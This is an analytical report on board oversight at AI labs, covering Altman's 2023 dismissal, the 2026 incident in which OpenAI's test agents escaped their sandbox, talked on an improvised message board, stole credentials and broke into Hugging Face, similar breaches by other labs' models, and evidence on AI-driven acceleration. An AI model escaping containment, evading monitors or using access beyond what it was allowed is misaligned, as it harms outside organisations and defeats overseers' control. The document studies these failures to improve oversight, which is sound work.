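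The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made its job harder, but it gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman, who had lost his seat on the board, resigned from the company the same day.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back, and threatened to leave for Microsoft if it refused. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. According to the Chinese magazine's account, Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal, signed too. He later said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

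Murati repeated her criticisms of Altman under oath more than two years after she signed, so her signature does not mean she had changed her mind about him. She may have thought losing the company would be worse than keeping him. The directors had asked what she thought of Altman, but they also needed to know whether she would support them if they dismissed him.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research team. The offer made the staff's threat to quit credible, because they could keep working together on similar technology with plenty of computing power. Many also stood to lose money, because the crisis put in doubt an upcoming sale of employees' shares to investors led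 by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some investors were considering suing the directors.

Toner said a company lawyer also pressured her in a way she described as intimidation (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The lawyer argued that the directors would breach their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart, and Toner answered that the nonprofit's mission came first. Under the business judgment rule, the lawyer's argument was probably weaker than it sounded, but a director may find it hard to ignore in the middle of a crisis.

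At one meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting it happen would be consistent with the mission. Her answer shocked people, but a charity that exists to make AI safe might reasonably decide that its own company was doing more harm than good. However, destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the work, because the staff would have gone to Microsoft and built similar models there, outside the nonprofit's control.

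The directors also considered merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that they discussed this with Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend, though he did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive of the other directors. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. By late Tuesday it had agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats and agreed to an investigation.

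### Safety or candour?

The evidence that Altman was dismissed in a fight over AI safety is weak, though the dismissal is often described that way. The only reason the board gave in its announcement was his lack of candour. When Shear took over, he said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. None of the testimony described here suggests that the directors thought a particular model was too dangerous to release, or that Altman had refused to delay one.

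Most of the complaints in Sutskever's memo were about how Altman managed people, and could have arisen at a company in any industry. Executives objected that he told them different things, encouraged rivalries and let disputes drag on. In one example from the memo, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those conditions. A board may dismiss a chief executive for managing people this way, but the dismissal doesn't make the company's next model safer.

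The complaints about the Deployment Safety Board are different because they allege that Altman was dishonest about a safeguard. Toner argued that enough incidents of this kind left the board unable to trust anything he told it. That would be a safety problem even if every model released so far had been harmless.

In 2024 Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection of events, and at the trial he rejected Sutskever's description of him as a liar. He expressed one regret, about his treatment of a former director, evidently Toner. He said he had believed the director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the situation with more grace and care.

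### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, sitting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, OpenAI's executives and the old board's advisers. Sutskever said in his deposition that the investigators had interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

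The summary attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board, and said it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat.

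These conclusions are compatible with much of what Toner said. She had complained mainly about honesty, and trust would likely have broken down if she was right, but also if suspicious directors had misread an informal manager. The published summary does not settle which happened, because it does not establish whether Altman gave the board false information about safety reviews, or examine the other allegations individually.

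The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal also doesn't help much, because few kinds of conduct oblige a board to dismiss its chief executive. The directors needed to know whether they could rely on what he told them, and a yes-or-no answer to that question would have been far more useful to their successors.

OpenAI never published a full report, the evidence behind the conclusions or a list of the people interviewed. Toner and McCauley objected in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and had not shown the report to employees, the press or the public. They also argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves when doing so conflicts with making a profit.

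Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept the two women's claims. They cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not led to the dismissal, and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman highly forthcoming. Their experience is some evidence of his openness, but it cannot show what he told other directors in 2022 and 2023. A chief executive who has just been reinstated after a dismissal also has a strong reason to keep his new board well informed.

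Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called safety a red herring, since the old board had accused Altman of a lack of candour all along. He is right that showing there was no dispute over safety does not answer that accusation. But he goes too far when he takes OpenAI's not saying that the board imagined the whole problem as proof that Altman's actions contributed to the breakdown. Companies leave things out of short public summaries for many reasons, including the risk of being sued, and a fuller account might have vindicated either side.

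### How the old board did on the five tests

The old board was poorly informed well before the memo arrived. The directors had no dependable way to learn what the Deployment Safety Board had approved, so they relied on Altman to tell them and sometimes found out by chance. When they did receive a large amount of evidence, most of it came from one executive who had a grievance against Altman.

Their **understanding** is harder to assess. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, later wrote that the directors seemed unaware of how easily users could get around its safeguards, and that they had not tried the model themselves. Sutskever thought that Toner and McCauley had some familiarity with the company's operations but found it hard to judge how much. However, the questions they faced in November 2023 required little technical knowledge, and a careful investigator with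 no background in AI could have checked most of the memo.

The three outside directors did better on **independence**, at least from Altman, since they were willing to dismiss him despite serious personal consequences. But they relied heavily on his accusers. OpenAI's lawyer also pointed out in the deposition that Toner had a past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This connection made the merger talks look bad, though it does not show that Toner acted for a rival, and directors with expertise in AI safety tend to know one another. Still, a board about to dismiss its chief executive should expect people to examine its own connections.

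Legally, the board had complete power, since investors had no vote and nobody could overrule the directors. The directors used that power to fire Sam Altman on a Friday and had lost it by the following Tuesday, because employees could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The case shows that legal authority gives a board little control when employees refuse to accept its decision.

The directors did **use** the concerns to reach a decision, which many boards fail to do. But they chose the most drastic option available without a workable plan for carrying it out, and they hadn't secured the support of the executives they were relying on. They also declined to give the staff any examples to support their accusation, so more than 700 people had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to evaluate it.

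### What a different structure could have prevented

Regular reports from the Deployment Safety Board to the directors would have prevented their worst information problems. The directors would have seen which additions to GPT-4 the committee had approved, and they would have learned about the test in India without someone having to mention it in a corridor. An internal auditor could have compared the two companies' releases with the committee's records.

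A larger board would also have helped. With nine directors, six of them independent, the board could have excluded Sutskever from the vote and still had more than enough votes for a majority. Altman would have found it much harder to change the outcome by removing Toner, so the directors would have had less reason to hurry or keep the allegations secret. If they had also had their own investigators, they could have questioned the people named in the memo before deciding. OpenAI has since replaced the single board with two overlapping ones.

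No committee structure would have kept OpenAI's staff from leaving, because they owned shares whose value depended on the company's success and a rich partner was willing to hire them all. A board can prepare for this by agreeing on a successor beforehand and giving staff as much of the evidence as it safely can. It might still lose if most of the staff would rather work for the chief executive than for the organisation's stated mission.

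In November 2026 Toner told The Verge's *Decoder* podcast that she would "of course" vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said that people would be in a bad position if their hopes for the future depended on one person being trustworthy, and argued for structures that involve more people and perspectives. That seems right whatever one thinks of Altman. It also applies to his accusers, because a board that doubts its chief executive should not have to rely on one other executive to tell it whether its doubts are justified.

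## What happened to safety warnings inside AI companies in 2026?

In 2023, two of OpenAI's most senior executives complained directly to its directors. Most of the known warnings in 2026 began with staff below executive level, who saw AI models getting out of their test environments or thought nobody was watching the tests closely enough. Some of these warnings reached executives, but there is little public evidence that any reached a director before OpenAI's models broke into another company.

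### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested how well its newest models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one, in environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents got online anyway, swapped information on a message board they had improvised, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

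OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. The agents also got into OpenAI's own research network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool OpenAI used to spot intruders, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI said that customers' data was unaffected. The main facts are well established because OpenAI has admitted them even though they embarrass it.

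An unreleased research model did most of the work. Only a few staff used the model, and OpenAI never meant to sell it, so it probably would not have come before the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) for approval. Directors were unlikely to learn what it was doing unless somebody told them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have noticed or heard |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other messages, and one uses a Hugging Face user's exposed credential | Nobody, as far as is known |
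| Around 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the test continues | On-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system | The leaders of the incident response, who do not know about the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | Whoever approved the restart, which is not public |
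| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, including OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | Executives, who get regular reports during the response |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part | The SSC, by this date at the latest |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |

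### Six weeks of missed signals

The team saw the agents online in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had known about the problem since then. Somebody at OpenAI did know, but it has not been made public which team this was, whether it told anyone senior, or what answer it got.

On 27 June the on-call staff traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using the message board. They advised that the test could continue. Their advice looks terrible now, but the mistake was easy to make because an agent that probes a network during a hacking test looks much like one doing what its testers asked.

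The agents then caused so much traffic that they knocked out the internal system they were using. Responders investigating on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders removed the exposed credentials, blocked the known way in and rebuilt the system, which also happened to wipe the message board. Two days later OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again with a new message board.

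According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the report, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The board's existence was the most important fact for their decision, and OpenAI staff had already detected it twice. One group had seen an agent using a board in May, and another had found it a week before the outage.

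Each group seems to have dealt with its own problem, but apparently nobody was responsible for combining what the groups knew, so this could happen without anyone hiding anything. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Some of the evidence was also in records that nobody had examined closely. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the agents had become increasingly likely to probe systems they were not supposed to touch. The training had sometimes rewarded them for it. If a director had asked in June whether the model was behaving properly, the company might have honestly given a completely wrong answer.

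OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the monitor during the investigation to catch behaviour it already knew had occurred. A test on unfamiliar misbehaviour would be more informative, especially since its chief scientist has warned that monitoring written reasoning is becoming less effective.

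Outside researchers think OpenAI missed even more. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Reuters in September that agents had taken over two accounts at Hugging Face and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May (The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). He and others who reviewed the files thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no evidence that they got in on this attempt.

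OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its August report describes an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a file. The researchers say the probing went beyond that description, and OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face of Wiedermann-Moeller's findings. Directors who relied on the August report for a complete history may therefore have lacked information that someone outside the company had found.

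### When executives and directors heard

OpenAI wrote that once it understood the scope of the incident, teams from across the company reported regularly to its executives. This account covers the response from about 20 July, so it doesn't show whether any executive had heard about the agents' internet access in May, the alert in June or the takeover of an internal system in early July.

The first detailed account of the delay came from anonymous sources. On 24 July, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters that OpenAI did not realise its own agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. One of their sources said Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI told it. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when the reporters asked what they were.

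OpenAI's own report later confirmed the broad sequence but gave a different date for the first contact between the companies. Reuters' sources and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf put it at around 20 July, whereas OpenAI wrote that it got in touch on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Both versions could be true if the first conversation was about whether OpenAI was a victim. A more serious claim in the Reuters story, that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, comes from a single unnamed person.

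The SSC had heard about the break-in by 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in only a day earlier, so the committee seems to have heard quickly once the company understood what had happened. OpenAI does not appear to have published when the committee first heard or who told it.

It is also unclear what the committee did next. Overseeing a review can mean questioning investigators every week or reading a draft at the end. The difference mattered outside the company too, because OpenAI used the committee's role to reassure people. When Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, demanded that OpenAI hand over complete records for independent study, a spokesperson pointed to the review and the SSC's oversight of it (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand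 transparency*).

Even less is known about the two full boards. Since most of the committee's members also sat on the company's board, some of that board's directors must have known by 21 July. There is no public record that either board met about the incident or voted on it, or that any director asked why the May observation had gone no further.

An outside inquiry could have answered that last question. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the three earlier occasions when OpenAI's staff had noticed something wrong.

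OpenAI now plans to fix how it escalates such problems. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging dangerous behaviour, and staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The company is also writing rules on which behaviour counts as severe, which teams must get involved and who may stop a test. These changes are sensible, but in the passage on escalation OpenAI does not specify when the SSC must hear about an incident. Even if a warning reached every relevant manager within an hour, someone could still have to decide whether to tell a director.

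California's anonymous reporting channel would not have closed this gap, because directors might not have heard about a report filed in late May until their next quarterly update in late August.

### The employees who emailed executives

On 29 September The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the break-in. In emails, they said they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. DT Next republished the story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

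The reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported even though the employees are unnamed. The article relies on the employees' word for the claims that OpenAI added no new security measures afterwards and that managers had dismissed similar questions for months or acted on them too slowly. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He added that it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. As quoted in the article, he did not deny that the emails existed or dispute what the executives wrote back.

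By this account, the executives read the warning, weighed it against the release schedule and decided to keep to the schedule, so the headline's word "ignored" is slightly inaccurate. For a board, this is more serious than an overlooked warning, because managers made a decision about risk that directors might have wanted to make themselves. Under OpenAI's charter, directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety, yet the executives gave a commercial deadline as their reason. If the question never reached the directors, that stricter rule did not apply to the decision.

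As the Times described it, the employees warned about poor monitoring in general and did not predict the break-in. Better monitoring might or might not have caught these particular agents. Still, the employees had pointed to the right weakness, and OpenAI has since concluded that it needed to monitor its tests much more closely.

Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. If the employees are right, directors who relied on Altman for news about security were getting it second-hand.

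The article gives one example of how managers received bad news. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared chat that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. One irritated message is minor, but employees with less standing than an outside company may notice it and hesitate to report the next flaw.

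Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, argued that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. Delaware law is unlikely to support the second demand, because nothing in the Times story suggests that the directors saw the emails. However, the directors have known about the allegation since 29 September, and if they never asked to see the emails after that, their inaction would be harder to defend.

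### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

Two days after the Times story, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry and was trying to get rival labs to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

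OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, quotes the Journal's unnamed sources, who alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

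The researchers described the reasons they had heard in posts on 8 October, which Forlini and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
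| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He did not leak company secrets, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

Korbak believed the real reason for his dismissal was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

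OpenAI denied this. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, its research leaders wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. OpenAI did not say what the breach was. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

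Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of mishandling information. They disagree about whether the accusation was true and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals, and neither side has published enough evidence to settle either question. OpenAI reasonably argues that employers should not make personnel files public, and a lab that shows researchers its most sensitive work has to be able to punish leaks. But if Korbak's account is true, the accusation against him was too vague for him to answer.

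The three also wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council, which they described as another body responsible for overseeing safety. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside assessors continuing access, to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked for the letter to circulate widely inside the company.

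In the letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had done his work with other labs "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", but they did not name the directors. If this is right, at least one safety researcher had direct contact with directors, which might have helped in May. That contact would not prove that the directors had approved everything he shared with outsiders. The claim is unusually easy to check because the directors know whether they spoke to him and what he told them.

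The letter also mentions a rumour inside OpenAI that someone had shared a board-level memo. The three researchers wrote that nobody had raised this with them before their dismissal, and that they believed the rumour was based on a mistake. If OpenAI's managers relied on the memo without asking the researchers about it, they made a similar mistake to the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 without first hearing his side, and they had far less reason to hurry.

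As of late October, the committee did not appear to have answered the letter publicly. It may have been making private enquiries, during which silence would be normal. The three had bypassed the company's managers by appealing to the committee, but the public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders, who were among those managers.

That reply accepted much of what the letter asked for. The research leaders wrote that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that an industry-wide commitment to monitorability was needed. They promised to be forgiving of mistakes made in good faith, but did not supply the clear rules on outside contact that the three had requested. Korbak had been working with METR while OpenAI, according to the letter, was still making up its policies as it went along, and his successors would want to know which conversations could get them fired.

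The departures damage reporting even if the three did break the rules. Their colleagues saw three prominent safety researchers leave at once, two of whom had helped investigate the company's worst incident, and have not learned what the offence was. Cautious employees will assume that the rules are stricter than they are. Someone who has noticed a problem like the one in May may then tell only a team leader.

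### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked outsiders during tests, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Anthropic announced these breaches itself, whereas Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Still, perhaps three months or more passed between the earliest tests and Anthropic's disclosure. It is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the breaches. A board would treat a delay in noticing them, which would mean the company's monitoring was poor, very differently from a delay in disclosing them, which would mean somebody had withheld the news.

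It is also unclear when Anthropic's directors or the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust heard. Company policy had required regular briefings for the trustees since 29 April, which gave the company an opportunity to tell them.

Meta had made a similar disclosure by 26 August, as Sabin noted, and Google had done so by the time of the Times story on 29 September. The Times reported that all three companies' models had got out of their test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. It is even harder to trace how the news reached directors at Google and Meta than at OpenAI.

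The Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked or tried to breach organisations, including websites of US government agencies, and reported that OpenAI had the largest known number of troubling incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, blamed bad security and sloppy training at OpenAI, though he thought its rivals were not much better. The count should be read with some care because outside researchers have been looking for traces of OpenAI's agents since July, and OpenAI has published a 37-page account of its own failures. A company that is examined less closely and publishes less will look safer than it is.

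OpenAI acknowledged some of the later incidents only after other people had reported them publicly, according to The Straits Times. Directors who first learn of an incident from the news have reason to question the company's reporting system as well as its models.

Anthropic also lost a researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned in early September, warning that AI could kill all humans, and left before his equity had vested, according to an NDTV report that month. Giving up the money makes it more likely that he was sincere, though not that he was right. His warning was about the technology as a whole, so Anthropic's directors could not test it by checking a log. They could ask him what he had seen at the company that worried him and whether he had raised it with anyone before he left. He may answer more freely than the colleagues who stayed, because he no longer has a job there to lose.

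## How can directors tell whether an executive's warning is right?

A sweeping warning usually contains smaller claims that the company's records can support or contradict. A board could test it in five steps:

1. Break it into claims that could prove false, with numbers and dates where possible.
2. Find out what evidence each claim rests on and who produced it.
3. Compare the claims with the company's own documents and with what the company does.
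4. Hear from staff who disagree, without the executive in the room.
5. Get at least one test that the executive does not control.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is a good test case because an outside group has since measured part of what he claimed. He published the essay on 12 September and addressed it to the industry and governments. Anthropic's directors would still have to work out how far it was true of their own company.

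### What Amodei claimed and proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for alarm. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks a swarm of agents that behaved as badly as the ones in that break-in, but were more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared a takeover of the internet within six to twelve months. It would use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

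He concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In his view a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three measures:

- Every frontier AI company gives embedded assessors continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
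- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

A single board can carry out only the first of these. Amodei also said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

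"Drastically faster" could mean 20 percent or tenfold, so directors would have to ask Amodei for a number before they could check it. The second column gives examples of more precise claims that they might agree on with him:

| What Amodei wrote, in short | A version directors could test |
|---|---|
| AI is advancing drastically faster | Our models' test scores have risen at least 1.5 times as fast since June as they did in 2025 |
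| AI itself is the main cause | Most of the speed-up would vanish if our researchers stopped using Claude |
| A swarm could soon take over the internet | By September 2027, agents in a sealed test network will be able to seize most of its machines and hold them for a week |
| Safety work needs time to keep up | Our monitors catch a smaller share of planted violations by the newest model than by last year's |
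| An extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk | Named safety projects would reach stated results by stated dates |

The last claim is easy to overlook, but it is the reason to expect a slowdown to help. If the safety teams can't list what they would do with the extra time, a delay might achieve little even if the danger is real.

### Is progress "drastically faster"?

Two of Anthropic's findings seem at first to conflict. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model that month. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate is a speed-up of at least 1.5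 times.

The first figure is a share of the work and the second is a speed. Suppose Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. A project would then take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The real effect could be smaller, because Claude takes time and people supervise it, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate who led the work, so directors might want people to re-rate a random sample.

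METR, one of the groups that examined the Hugging Face break-in, then measured the pace of AI progress from inside Anthropic. It had access to internal data, staff and the results of unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

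Even METR's result is compatible with the system card. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, just short of a doubling. METR also had newer data. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it counted models Anthropic had not released. Three of those finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

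Amodei therefore seems to have been broadly right about his own company. If a lab makes two years' progress in one, any safety plan that assumed the old pace will fall behind, whether or not "drastically" is the right word. METR's findings support him less well on timing, because METR dates the acceleration from October 2025 and thinks causes other than AI played a large part at first. METR also studied only Anthropic, while Amodei was writing about the whole field. The benchmarks cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

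A more pressing question for Anthropic's directors is whether the company has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it has. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. The board doesn't need to wait for that publication, since it can ask McCandlish directly whether the company has crossed the threshold and what the policy then requires.

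### What the evidence rests on

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than the benchmarks suggest. In informal polls, staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

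In a 2025 trial described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, METR asked 16 experienced software developers to list real tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to speed them up by 24 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. They mostly used models from early 2025 or before, so the slowdown is probably out of date. But the gap between their estimates and the measured times is still a good reason for directors to distrust a warning or reassurance that depends on how fast the work seems to staff.

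Anthropic had also used a staff survey in its Risk Report of February 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Four months later, Amodei warned of that kind of acceleration. A director who had read the review could have asked him whether his warning was based on the same evidence as the report.

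Directors can also see evidence that the public cannot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the February report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's full report in November ran to about 100 pages, and before it was published Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Neither reason applies to Anthropic's directors, who must keep the company's secrets.

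### Whether the company acts on the warning

Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared, and finished training another unreleased model in September or October. Amodei had said that training would continue, so this does not make him a hypocrite. The directors could still compare the schedule of training runs and releases, as it stood on 1 September, with what happened. If every date stayed the same, they could ask Amodei what the company had slowed down. He has also written that Anthropic gave up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission, and the board could ask when it did so and how much it gave up.

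Anthropic has begun working with embedded assessors, as Amodei promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes this but says the labs have not granted the full employee-like access they announced. He also objects that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic concludes it cannot build AI safely, but doesn't explain why he believes it can or how he would find out he was wrong. That criticism seems fair, and directors could address it by having Amodei write down in advance which test results would make him stop.

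Directors can also check whether the company has kept its older promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third level. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025, its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The main list of policy versions did not flag this change, which appeared only in a marked-up document linked from the same page. Labs do need to change their rules as they learn, but a board that keeps its own list of promises would notice a change like this one.

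### Hearing the people who disagree

When a chief executive warns of a danger, some of his staff may think he is exaggerating it to win support for regulation, and others may think he is playing it down to protect the company's share price. Neither group is likely to say so in front of him, so directors would have to hear from staff without him present. At Anthropic, they would also have to do so without the chief executive's sister Daniela, who chairs the board.

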